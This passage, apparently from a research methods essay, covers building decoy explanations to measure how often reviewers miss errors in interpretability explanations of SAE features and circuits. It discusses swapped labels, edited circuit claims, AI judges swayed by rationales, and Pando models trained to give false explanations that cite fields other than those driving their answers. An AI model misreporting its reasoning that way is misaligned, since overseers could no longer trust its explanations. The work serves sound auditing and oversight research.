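| Step-by-step reasoning, written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. To separate this from a change in their ability to tell answers apart, the researchers calculated two measures. If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, R the share of right answers it rejects, and z the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

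- Discrimination: d′ = z(W) − z(R)
- Criterion: c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily. The three kinds of rationale lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45 on average. They raised d′ by less than 0.1, which could be due to chance. Generic text with no real argument raised c by 0.08, and reasoning borrowed from a different question raised it by 0.95. The shift towards acceptance therefore seems to come from specific support for the answer rather than from added text.

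The judges Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw a rationale, although Luna became more accepting on a second dataset. The study used no human judges, so these effects may differ in size for people who review explanations of features.

The safest rule is to treat decoys exactly like the genuine explanations in the same test. If reviewers normally see a single sentence, a decoy should be one sentence, and if genuine explanations include rationales, decoys and true controls need them too. Suppose that rationales affect a reviewer as they affected the average judge, and that the explainer made 100 genuine errors, all with rationales. The reviewer rejects about 30 and misses about 70. If the decoys have no rationales, the reviewer will miss about 58% of them. Applying that rate to the 30 rejections, the experimenter will estimate that the reviewer missed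 only about 41 genuine errors.

When rationales are necessary, the same model should write them for true and false explanations, using the same prompt. Cai and colleagues' prompt for plain rationales tells the model to write 80 to 100 words as if it had arrived at the answer itself, without inventing visual details. Invented details would be a particular problem in a decoy, because a reviewer who finds that a quoted passage doesn't exist could reject the decoy without noticing that the explanation itself is wrong. The rationales don't need persuasive language, since across 41 persuasion techniques there was no correlation between how rhetorical the arguments were and how much they reduced the rejection of wrong answers.

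Decoys produced from poor evidence have an advantage over deliberately written ones because the explainer can write its reasoning together with the explanation, as it would in ordinary use. A separate model asked to write a wrong explanation has to construct an argument for it, and that argument may be unusually careful or vague. To measure how much the rationales matter, an experimenter can show each decoy and each true control with a rationale to half of the reviewers and without one to the other half, then compare the two groups' miss rates and false alarms.

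## Swapping explanations between features

Swapping pairs the explanation of one feature, the donor, with the activating examples of another, the recipient. For example, "Names of months in legal documents" becomes a decoy when it is paired with examples from a feature that is active on chess openings. Swapping creates no new text, so it avoids the traces of style that a writer model may leave in the decoys it produces.

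Swapping explanations takes little work, and the explainer wrote every sentence in the decoys. Choosing the donor feature is hard, because an explanation from a distant feature will be absurd, while one from a close feature may be true of the target.

### What the text can give away

Suppose an experimenter has 100 features with verified explanations, picks 50 at random, and shuffles the explanations among those 50 so that no feature keeps its own. The reviewer still sees the same 100 explanations, and each has the same 50% chance of being misplaced, whatever its wording. A reviewer who rejects all explanations longer than eight words will, on average, reject equal shares of the swapped and unswapped ones. This isn't guaranteed for decoys that are edited or written by a model.

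The guarantee no longer holds if the experimenter then discards some of the swaps. A broad explanation such as "plural nouns" is true of many features, so a check that each decoy is false will often remove it. The remaining decoys will be unusually specific, and a reviewer could learn that vague explanations are usually correct.

Swapping in pairs solves this problem. The experimenter keeps two features, A and B, only if each explanation is true of its own feature and false of the other. This gives four possible items: A with its own explanation, A with B's, B with its own, and B with A's. Each reviewer sees one of the four, and equal numbers of reviewers see each. Each explanation is true for half of the reviewers who see it and false for the other half, so no rule based on the text alone can beat chance, however many pairs the experimenter discarded. If the experimenter wants fewer decoys,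 every pair can use the same lower share of them.

Reviewers should see only one item from each swapped pair. Someone who saw "years in legal documents" on the month feature and "names of months in legal documents" on a year feature could work out that the explanations had been swapped.

The mismatch between the explanation and the examples remains visible, as it should, because the reviewer has to check for it. But a reviewer can notice a large mismatch at a glance. Swaps also don't work well with rationales, because a rationale that quotes the donor's passages will not match the recipient's, and a newly written one brings back the problem of style.

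### Four ways to choose a donor

The simplest method is to give each feature an explanation chosen at random from another feature. Most explanations swapped this way are false but too easy to reject. When Chen shuffled explanations among features, their average correlation with the real activations fell to about 4% of its original value.

The other methods look for a donor that is close to the recipient in some respect:

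- **Direction.** The cosine similarity of two features is d₁·d₂ / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖), where d₁ and d₂ are their columns in the sparse autoencoder's matrix W_dec.
- **Activations.** The Jaccard similarity is |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|, where S₁ and S₂ are the sets of tokens or passages on which the two features are active.
- **Text.** A language model converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the experimenter computes the cosine similarity of the two lists.

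*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* in effect tested donors chosen by direction. As a baseline for its trained explainers, it gave each of 1,550 features of Llama-3.1-8B the Neuronpedia label of the feature with the most similar direction. The donated labels had an average simulation score of 33.7 out of 100, more than three-quarters of the 43.3 for the features' own labels. A model rated the donated labels' similarity to the originals at 58.5 out of 100 on average, where 50 means "somewhat related" and 75 "related and fairly similar". Many of these swaps would probably fail a falsity check, although simulation scores are lenient towards overly broad explanations.

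With 1,024 candidate donors per layer instead of about 128,000, both scores fell to roughly 55% of those values. An experimenter who looks for donors among only 300 verified explanations will therefore find few close ones. It is better to search the whole dictionary for promising pairs first, then verify both explanations in each pair. Results also vary between models. For Gemma-2-9B, the nearest donors' labels scored only 32 to 33 for similarity, a little above "mostly unrelated".

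### When similar features are active

Two features with similar directions may be active on the same text or on completely different text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared feature pairs whose cosine similarity was at least 0.7 to pairs below 0.3, matched for how often the features were active. The percentages are averages over many sparse autoencoders. The last column is an inference about swaps, which the paper did not study.

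| Where the two features are active | Similar directions | Dissimilar directions | Likely result of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same tokens | 27.4% | 2.1% | True explanation |
| One mostly within the other | 16.1% | 1.2% | Too broad or too narrow |
| Partly the same tokens | 34.9% | 16.7% | Unclear |
| Largely separate tokens | 21.6% | 80.0% | False explanation |

If an experimenter used similar directions without any further check, over a quarter of the decoys could be true.

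Separate activations don't guarantee a good decoy either. In one pair from Pythia-160M, a feature is active on "they" and its neighbour on "he" and "she". Swapping their explanations would make both false, but a reviewer who sees "he" marked in every example will reject "the pronoun 'they'" at once. In a pair from Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active in "It is set in common time" and the other in "He was promoted to flight lieutenant". An explainer could easily describe both as "forms of the verb 'be'". If it did, the swap would change nothing.

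Useful close donors may also be uncommon. Zhang and Wang asked GPT-5.6 Sol to compare the contexts of feature pairs that had similar directions but largely separate activations. It consistently identified two distinct subclasses of one category, such as singular and plural pronouns, in 15.8% of these pairs and in 3.3% of a comparison group with dissimilar directions. But it had too little evidence to judge more than half of the pairs in each group.

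A feature's direction determines what it adds to the model's activations, while a separate set of weights, W_enc, determines when it is active. Donors with similar directions are therefore especially risky when the explanation describes a feature's effect. Zhang and Wang describe one feature that is active on "the" and another active on possessives such as "whose". The two were active together on only 7 tokens, and separately on 316 and 57. But adding either direction to the model made "aim" more likely as the next word, by similar amounts. An explanation of this effect would be true of both features.

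Two features can also have similar directions without representing similar things. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that in some models a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in activations, and about 1% of features contain part of it. If this direction accounts for 30% of the squared length of each of two features, it alone can contribute 0.3 to their cosine similarity, whatever else they represent. These features are rare, but they made up 94% of the 50 most important in GPT-2, so they could be common in a test that selects features by importance. Removing the dominant direction before comparing features avoids the problem.

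Zhang and Wang found that similarity between texts is only moderately related to similarity between directions, with a rank correlation of 0.42 over 95,206 pairs. Another drawback of choosing donors by text is that the most similar explanation may be identical to the one it replaces.

### How often a swap is accidentally true

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured a narrow form of collision by counting features with identical labels. The study used 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. These features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in 18 places in the two models. On average, knowing a label left as much uncertainty about which feature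 it described as a choice among about seven equally likely features.

These counts allow a simple calculation of the risk from random swaps. If N features carry labels and n_c of them have label c, the chance that a random donor and recipient have the same label is

P = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

There are 722 × 721 = 520,562 ways to choose a donor and a different recipient. In 14,262 of them, both features share one of the fifteen most common labels, with "plural nouns" accounting for 101 × 100 = 10,100. A random swap would therefore replace one of these fifteen labels with an identical one about 2.7% of the time. None of the other labels has more than eight features, so together they can add at most 0.2 percentage points.

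Identical labels are easy to exclude, but many collisions involve labels with different wording. Five of the fifteen labels are "plural nouns", "plural animate nouns", "plural inanimate nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) and "plural subjects", which together cover 193 features. About 7% of random swaps would exchange explanations within this group. Some of the swapped explanations would be false. For example, "plural animate nouns" is too narrow for a feature that is also active on "tables". But a reviewer could reasonably accept many of the others.

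The risk is much higher with close donors. If the experimenter always chose the donor with the most similar text, every feature that shares its label with another feature would receive an identical label. In this collection, that would happen in 82.1% of swaps instead of about 3%. Choosing donors by direction or activations also raises the risk, but less directly, because the explainer receives similar passages for features that are active on the same tokens.

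These percentages shouldn't be applied to other sets of features. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels refer to singular or plural forms, so the collection covers a narrow range of concepts and probably contains more repetition than a random sample would. The labels also average about three words. Explainers usually produce longer sentences, which are less likely to match word for word but can still mean the same thing. For one feature, *SAEVerbalizer* gives "gu- prefix" where Neuronpedia has "Gu followed by letters or syllables".

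McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as human ones, because explainers have less evidence and a generic explanation can score well. This is plausible but untested. The study is a single-author reanalysis with a small discrepancy in its counts. It lists 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, which makes 746 after removing the one reported duplicate, but it gives the total as 722.

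### Testing a swap

McCann points out that ordinary scores can't reveal a collision. If two features have the same explanation and are active on the same test passages, the explanation gets the same score for both. Readers therefore can't tell from a high score for the donor whether its explanation is false of the recipient.

McCann's proposed remedy, the discrimination score, uses passages on which similar features differ. For a feature f, it takes the k features with the highest Jaccard similarity to f. For each neighbour g, it samples a passage t⁺ on which only f is active and a passage t⁻ on which only g is active. A judge J reads f's explanation E(f) and estimates how likely the feature is to be active on each passage. The score is the share of comparisons in which t⁺ gets the higher estimate, averaged over the neighbours:

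S(f) = (1/k) Σ_g P[J(t⁺, E(f)) > J(t⁻, E(f))]

A score near 1 means the explanation distinguishes f from its neighbours, and one near 0.5 means it fits f and its neighbours about equally well. McCann proposed the score without testing it.

Only one neighbour matters for a swap, so the experimenter uses the donated explanation to compare passages on which only the donor is active with passages on which only the recipient is active. Ties should count as half a success. McCann's formula counts them as failures, so an explanation that fits both features perfectly could score close to 0. The suggested four comparisons per neighbour are too few to judge one swap. With 32 comparisons, 26 successes give a score of 0.81 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.91, which is good evidence that the explanation fits the donor better than the recipient.

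This test isn't sufficient, however, because it ignores passages that activate both features. Suppose the month feature has a neighbour that is active on years in legal documents, such as "2019" in "the 3rd day of March 2019". In the invented sample of 1,000 passages, 40 activate the month feature, 45 activate the year feature, and 34 activate both. The judge will easily tell apart the passages that activate only one feature. For example, "years in legal documents" clearly fits "the 2018 accounts" better than "rent is due each March". The discrimination score is therefore close to 1.

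But "years in legal documents" was also one of the edited decoys, and it has the same problem here, because it is nearly true of the month feature if the judge considers whole passages. Suppose it fits 47 passages, of which 42 activate the year feature and 33 the month feature. Its intersection over union (IoU) is then 0.84 for the year feature and 0.61 for the month feature. The month feature's own explanation scores 0.78, only 0.17 higher, so the swap fails the acceptance rule, which requires a gap of more than 0.3.

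If the judge considers individual tokens instead, the IoU for the month feature falls to about zero, and the swap passes easily. The right test depends on whether the reviewer sees marked tokens. Without them, the reviewer has little reason to reject "years in legal documents". If "March" and "September" are marked, the decoy is clearly false but perhaps too easy to reject.

A swap should therefore pass three tests, all using the same kind of evidence that the reviewer will have:

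1. The donated explanation has a much lower IoU for the recipient than the recipient's own explanation does.
2. It also has a much lower IoU for the recipient than for the donor.
3. Its discrimination score is clearly above 0.5.

The first test shows that the decoy is false. The second checks that the explanation predicts the donor's activations much better than the recipient's, which the paired design requires. The third checks that this difference exists between two similar features and doesn't come only from unrelated passages. For pairs, the experimenter has to run all three tests in both directions.

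The third test is impossible when one feature is active only where the other is. For example, another feature might be active on months in any kind of text and have the explanation "names of months". No passage activates the narrower feature alone, so there is nothing to compare. The general feature is still probably the best donor in the example, because its explanation has the same fault as one that drops the context, and IoU can confirm that it is false for the narrower feature. The swap also works in reverse, because "names of months in legal documents" would cover only about a quarter of the general feature's passages. For nested features, the experimenter should rely on the first two tests.

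A general feature can be narrower than its label suggests. Zhang and Wang describe feature absorption, in which a feature for a broad concept fails to activate on some specific cases because other features activate on them instead. If the general feature were inactive on months in contracts, "names of months" would be too broad even for the donor, so it might not qualify as a true control.

### Which genuine errors swaps can imitate

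An explanation taken from another feature describes that feature's examples, so whether it resembles a genuine error depends on which feature it comes from. The only error that a random swap reproduces exactly is a clerical one, such as labels shifted by one row in a file.

Nested donors produce the decoys most like common errors, because their explanations are too broad or too narrow for the target feature. Donors with the same trigger but a different context, such as "names of months in news reports", produce decoys that resemble explanations with the wrong context. A donor active on a neighbouring word can produce a decoy that seems to confuse what activates a feature with what it promotes, as in the example with years.

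Swaps can also imitate an explanation that leaves out one of a feature's meanings. *SAGE* (2025) notes that explanations written in a single pass often fail to account for features with several distinct patterns. If a recipient is active on both clothing and the name Ernest, an explanation taken from a clothing feature would cover only the clothing. But this swap requires a recipient with a verified explanation of both meanings and a donor that matches one of them, and such pairs are likely to be rare.

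Some genuine errors describe a concept that may have no feature in the dictionary. *SAEVerbalizer* includes a feature that is active on the word "forever", which Neuronpedia labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states". A swap could produce this error only if another feature did respond to lasting states. The same applies to *SAEExplainer*'s example of a feature for "Hates" with the label "third-person singular verbs". Editing an explanation or using a writer model can produce these false generalisations directly.

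Swaps also poorly imitate what may be the most common genuine error, a confident label on a feature with no coherent pattern. Any explanation taken from another feature would be false of such a feature, but it would probably fit none of the examples, whereas an explainer's own label usually fits a few. The paired design also fails here, because the incoherent feature has no true explanation to swap.

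## Decoys for circuit explanations

A circuit explanation covers several components, and most of its claims are causal. A feature explanation such as "names of months in legal documents" describes when the feature is active, so a reviewer can check it by reading passages. A circuit claim such as "this attention head carries the second number to the end of the prompt, and the model needs it there" is about what would happen without the head, so checking it requires disabling the head and looking at the model's answers.

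The number of claims also complicates scoring. Suppose a decoy makes nine true claims and one false one, and a reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of true claims. The reviewer then has a 37% chance of rejecting the decoy because of a true claim, even without noticing the false one. Reviewers should therefore mark the claim they think is wrong, and the experimenter should count a decoy as caught only if the reviewer marks the altered claim.

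### Five decoys from one circuit

Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, can complete sums such as "12+35+41=". In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) started from a circuit for this task that other researchers had published in 2025 and studied ten of the model's components. They tested the components on 99 sums that the model gets right.

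In their explanation, three attention heads copy the three numbers, A, B and C, to the last token. Head 21 in layer 16 (L16H21) copies A, L15H13 copies B and L15H3 copies C. Two more heads, L15H31 and L16H1, also copy C, but they matter mainly when L15H3 is disabled. The MLP in layer 20 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) then does some of the arithmetic, in a form that is hard to read. Four components in later layers seem to contain the answer, but the model can do without any one of them.

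Each decoy in this table changes one part of that explanation. Accuracy is 100% before any intervention.

| Edit | Decoy | Result that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange two roles | "L16H21 carries B, and L15H13 carries A" | Accuracy falls to 10% if L16H21 can't read A, and doesn't change if it can't read B |
| Reverse the direction of influence | "L15H31 carries C, and L15H3 takes over if L15H31 fails" | Accuracy is 98% without L15H31 and 75% without L15H3 |
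| Omit a necessary component | "The model needs only the heads that carry the numbers" | Accuracy is 74% without the layer 20 MLP |
| Add an idle component | "The model needs the layer 31 MLP to write the answer" | Accuracy is 99% without it |
| Claim more than the experiment shows | "The layer 20 MLP adds A and B, ignoring C" | Giving this MLP the output it would have for a different C changes the answer in 27% of sums |

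The exchange is easy to catch if reviewers can see where each head attends, because L16H21 puts 98% of its attention on A. Exchanging the two backup heads would be harder to catch, but it might not be false enough to serve as a decoy. With L15H3 disabled, accuracy falls from 75% to 41% if L15H31 can't read C, and to 52% if L16H1 can't. A reviewer could reasonably accept either head as the first backup.

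The reversal in the table involves two heads, both in layer 15, so a reviewer can't reject it from the layer numbers alone. A reviewer could reject a more obvious reversal that way, such as "the layer 20 MLP determines which numbers the heads in layers 15 and 16 read", because information in such a model passes from lower layers to higher ones.

An explanation that omits something is incomplete but not necessarily false. The decoy in the table would be incomplete but not false without the word "only". If the explainer's usual explanations don't claim to be complete, the experimenter has to ask reviewers whether anything necessary is missing.

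It is also hard to be sure that a component is idle. Disabling L16H1 alone doesn't lower accuracy, but once the other two heads that carry C are off, disabling it lowers accuracy from 41% to 12%. The late components might back each other up in the same way. Before using the layer 31 MLP in a decoy, an experimenter should disable it together with the other late components.

Finally, a claim that goes beyond the evidence may still be true. These experiments used only addition, so they don't support the claim that "the same heads carry the numbers in subtraction", but showing that it is false would require testing subtraction. The claim about adding A and B works as a decoy because another experiment contradicts it.

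### How agents get circuits wrong

Khan and colleagues also measured how often AI agents explain circuits incorrectly. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles are known. Each model began as a short program, such as one that counts or sorts. Software turned the program into a transformer, and further training made its weights look more natural while keeping each component's role.

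The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component it makes observations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code for a causal test. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three proposals in total. If all three fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
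|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role, out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Two language models judged the descriptions, and the lower score counted. People rated the test plans for only 17 components and agreed only moderately.

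Khan and colleagues conclude that most failures occur in validation. The three strongest models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their own observations, but then tested those roles with incomplete plans or with code that didn't run, often because of mistakes with array shapes or library functions. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but could run only about half of its code, while Claude planned weaker tests but could run more of its code.

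The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Removing the validation stage lowered the quality of role descriptions by at most 0.07 for any model. If validation had been catching many wrong proposals, removing it should have lowered quality more. Wrong proposals seem to arise before validation, even when they fit the observations, and the agents' tests seem too weak to eliminate them.

Wrong explanations are often partly right. One benchmark model outputs the running fraction of tokens that are "x", using an attention head that averages equally over all earlier tokens. An agent correctly described the head as computing this fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the "x" tokens. Qwen often added details that its observations didn't support, such as specific roles for individual neurons.

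Three people rated the agents' descriptions of the ten components in the arithmetic circuit. Claude had eight right and two partly right, GPT-5.4 had six right and three partly right, and Gemini had one right and two partly right. Gemini often treated a component as necessary because its output resembled the answer. The idle-component decoy contains the same mistake, so there is direct evidence that it resembles a genuine error, but there is much less evidence that reversals do.

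### A flawed experiment beside the conclusion

Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers. If reviewers normally see the experiments, a realistic decoy may need to pair a flawed experiment with a fluent conclusion. Reviewers would too easily catch a false claim if a sound experiment contradicted it, and a false claim with no experiment would look unlike the agent's other reports.

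For the head that computes a running fraction, one agent planned to disable the head and measure how the output changed. The output should change whether the head attends to all tokens equally or mainly to "x", so the test can't distinguish the two. A decoy could combine the false claim that the head attends mainly to "x" with this experiment and its real result. The reviewer would have to notice that the result doesn't support that claim.

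For the layer 31 MLP, the decoy could cite a result from the logit lens, which reads a component's output as if it were the model's final prediction. The right answer is among the lens's top five predictions for 57% of the sums. This figure is genuine, but it doesn't show that the model needs the MLP, and the decoy's report wouldn't include a test that disables the MLP.

The results in a decoy should always be real, for the same reason that a rationale shouldn't contain invented details. One way to do this, similar to giving an explainer poor evidence, is to let an agent investigate a verified circuit without its tools for causal tests, or with only one attempt at running code, and keep the reports whose conclusions are false.

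The true explanations used as controls need weak experiments too. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the benchmark tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed stages. It ran a causal test in 15 cases, relied on observations in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the model in 4. But it described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, in about 77% of cases. A reviewer who rejects every poorly tested explanation will therefore reject many true ones. It would help to ask reviewers separately whether the conclusion is true and whether the experiment supports it.

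### Why famous circuits make poor material

Published papers are the obvious source of verified circuit explanations, but these explanations may be incomplete, and reviewers may remember them. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those that human researchers had published for six circuit tasks, including comparing years, completing acronyms and tracking which object is in which box. The agent often agreed with the published explanations, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request.

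Some disagreements were due to the published explanations. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in a check of 150 passages, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. In the published explanation of the task with boxes, a group of 40 heads fetches the correct object, but 28 of them attended most strongly to that object in fewer than half of 500 examples. These heads may still favour the correct object on average, since each prompt mentions several objects. But the published description can't safely be used as a true control for every one of them.

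The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small and completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the published explanation, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the end. When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without showing it experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles. A reviewer with this knowledge could reject a decoy about a name mover head without looking at the evidence, so the measured miss rate would be too low.

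A reviewer can also accept a false explanation because it matches a mistaken memory. From memory, GPT-5 labeled two first-layer heads, L0H1 and L0H10, as previous-token heads, but their published role is to detect the repeated name. A decoy with the same mistake might therefore seem correct to GPT-5.

A model's recall of a published circuit is easy to overlook. While analysing the circuit, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and it mostly avoided the published terms. Haklay and colleagues tested whether it was using the evidence by mixing the experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply only when the shuffled results had a weight above 70%, so it depended on the evidence to some extent but may also have used memory. An experimenter can run the same check on a model reviewer, and can ask models and people what they know about a circuit before the test. Khan and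 colleagues left the famous circuit out of their benchmark to avoid recall.

Choosing obscure circuits only partly prevents a model from recognising or guessing the published explanation. Claude didn't recognise the circuit for tracking boxes, but it guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one from the task alone. The arithmetic circuit was published after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models that Khan and colleagues tested, but newer models may have been trained on text about it.

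### Confirming that a circuit decoy is false

The acceptance rule for features compares how well two explanations predict activations. For a circuit, the experimenter needs an intervention for which the true explanation and the decoy predict different results. Disabling a component shows whether the model's output depends on it. Activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt, shows what information the component carries. For example, when Khan and colleagues replaced L16H21's output with its output for a different A, the model gave the answer to the sum with that A 98% of the time. This result fits the claim that L16H21 carries A and contradicts the claim that it carries B.

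The measured size of an effect depends on the intervention method. Setting the output of the layer 20 MLP to zero reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points, while disabling it a different way reduced accuracy by 19. It is safer to use a decoy only if several methods contradict it, and to repeat the intervention with possible backup components disabled.

Decoys that exchange the roles of two heads need an extra check, because the exchange changes nothing if the heads do the same job. Haklay and colleagues propose a test based on exchanging the heads' weights. They first exchange the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ), and separately exchange those that determine what it writes (OV). The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much each exchange changes the model's next-token predictions, and the distance between the heads is

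distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

If the distance is small, exchanging the two heads' roles in the explanation may produce another true explanation, so the pair is unsuitable. A large distance is weaker evidence that the roles differ, because heads in different layers receive different inputs, and exchanging the heads might disrupt the model even if their roles are similar.

The researchers tested the measure by checking whether heads in the same published group were closer to each other than to heads in other groups. They used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct groups. Published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 in five circuits, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The measure therefore contains some information about roles, but the scores are too low to rely on it for a single pair of heads. It also works only on attention heads, not MLPs.

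### Models with a planted rule

Training a model to follow a known rule is another way to be certain that a decoy is false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B. Each copy answers a yes-or-no question about a car, a film or a possible policy violation, described by ten fields such as price and colour. A randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields determines the correct answer. The researchers kept only copies that followed their rule in more than 95% of validation cases.

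They also trained some of the copies to give false explanations of their answers. For these, they generated a second decision tree of the same depth from entirely different fields. A model's answer might depend on oversight, logging and risk, while its explanation cites the user's authorisation and trust score. An experimenter could use the second tree as a decoy and know exactly which fields it gets wrong.

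A decoy rule based on unrelated fields would be easy to catch. It agrees with the true rule only about half the time, so ten labelled examples will almost always contradict it. Replacing just one field or moving one threshold in the true rule should give a more realistic error, and the experimenter can still count exactly how many cases the altered rule gets wrong.

Reviewers also need evidence that can expose the error. Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents ten labelled examples from each model and asked them to predict its other answers. For models trained without explanations, the agents were 75.0% accurate with the examples alone. They were 79.7% accurate when they also received relevance patching results, which estimate how much each field contributes to an answer, but only 73.3% accurate when they also received a circuit trace. A reviewer who sees only circuit traces might miss a false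 rule because the traces contain too little information about it.

With a planted rule, we know for certain which fields determine the answer, but not which components use them. The rule can confirm that "the decision depends on logging and risk", but testing a claim that a particular head reads the logging field still requires an intervention. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models represent the rule internally as a decision tree, and they accept that short rules in specially trained models are less realistic than the behaviour auditors face in practice.

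The models in AgenticInterpBench have components with known roles, but they are even further from ordinary language models. Their circuits average 1.94 components, and the largest has ten. Gemini's results suggest that this difference matters. It had the highest task accuracy and the best role descriptions on the benchmark, yet it was the worst of the three models on the arithmetic circuit, where seven of its ten descriptions were wrong. This is only one circuit, but miss rates on decoys from built models could be just as poor at predicting how reviewers handle natural ones.

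## Matching the kinds and difficulty of genuine mistakes

In a method that Mills developed in 1972, one member of a software testing team plants errors in a program and another looks for them. The team uses the share found to estimate how many real errors it has missed. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), this method has worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones, perhaps because people tend to plant simple faults. Decoy explanations could fail in the same way if they contain mostly simple errors.

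### What has to be equal

The same reviewers, given the same evidence and time, should miss decoys of each type as often as they miss genuine errors of that type. Equal overall miss rates aren't enough because differences between types can cancel out. Suppose reviewers miss 60% of decoys that are too broad and 20% of those that are too narrow, but 40% of genuine errors of either type. If the two types are equally common, both overall miss rates are 40%. If 80% of both decoys and genuine errors are too broad, the miss rate for decoys rises to 52%, while the rate for genuine errors stays at 40%.

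Reviewers have to check decoys and genuine errors under the same working conditions, because those conditions can change the miss rate considerably. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), language models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. When GPT-4.1 had to give its verdict before its reasons, it accepted 1.8% of the faulty designs and rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. When it had to reason step by step first, it accepted 8.8% of the same faulty designs and rejected 19.3% of the correct ones. Decoys that match genuine errors under one review procedure may therefore not match them under another.

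### Running a pilot

The experimenter first sorts the decoys and the reference set by type and severity. One measure of severity is how far an explanation's intersection over union (IoU) falls below that of the true explanation. Two severity bands, such as gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 and gaps above 0.5, are probably enough, because adding more leaves fewer errors to compare within each band.

Some genuine errors will have no counterpart among the decoys. For example, an explainer could easily write "dates in legal documents", and auditors might reasonably call it wrong, but it is too close to the truth to pass the falsity check for decoys. The experimenter should leave such mild errors out of the comparison and report how common they are, since the decoys can't show how often reviewers miss them. Errors on features with no coherent pattern also need a separate group.

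Next, reviewers judge a random mixture of decoys, genuine errors and true controls without knowing which are which. People who audited the reference set can't take part because they would recognise the errors. Reviewers should write down what is wrong with each explanation they reject. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected explanations at random would show equal miss rates on decoys and genuine errors, even if the two were very different.

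Mahmud's study shows how often a reviewer can reject a faulty design for the wrong reason. Two language models checked the reasons behind 1,309 correct rejections, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every reason the models judged false. Overall, 94% of the rejections named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, rejected 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

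If reviewers catch one type of decoy too often, their written reasons may show which detail gave it away, so the experimenter can choose less conspicuous edits.

Keeping only the decoys that pilot reviewers missed can make the set seem harder than it is. Suppose that three reviewers each judge 100 decoys, and every decoy has a 40% chance of fooling each reviewer. About 35 decoys will fool at least two of the three. The pilot miss rate on those 35 will be about 73%, but new reviewers will miss only about 40% of them. Any revised set therefore needs a second pilot, preferably with genuine errors that the experimenter didn't use in the first.

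### Reweighting the miss rates

If decoys match genuine errors within each type but the types occur in different proportions, the experimenter can correct the miss rate by calculation. If g_t is the share of genuine errors that belong to type t, and m_t is the miss rate on decoys of that type, the corrected miss rate is

m = Σ g_t m_t

Suppose reviewers miss 50% of decoys that are too broad and 20% of those that are too narrow. With equal numbers of each, the miss rate is 35%. If 70% of genuine errors are too broad and 30% too narrow, the corrected rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%. This six-point correction changes the estimated number of missed errors by more than six per 100 genuine errors. If reviewers reject 59 of 100 genuine errors, the uncorrected rate gives an estimate of about 32 missed errors, while the corrected rate gives the right number, 41.

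The weights must come from a random audit. Of the 59 errors that reviewers noticed, 35 are too broad. That is 59% instead of 70%, so weights based on noticed errors would give a miss rate of about 38%.

Reweighting corrects only one of two possible differences. If d_t is the share of decoys of type t, and M_t is the miss rate on genuine errors of that type, the overall miss rate on genuine errors minus the rate on decoys is

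Σ (g_t − d_t) m_t + Σ g_t (M_t − m_t)

The first sum comes from the mix of types and disappears after reweighting. The second comes from differences in difficulty within each type. If reviewers in the example actually miss 60% of genuine broad errors, the true miss rate is 48%, and the corrected rate of 41% is still seven percentage points too low.

Reweighting also can't help with error types that have no decoys. If a third of the genuine errors are confident labels on incoherent features and all the decoys are edited explanations, the corrected rate applies only to the other two thirds.

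### How many judgements a match requires

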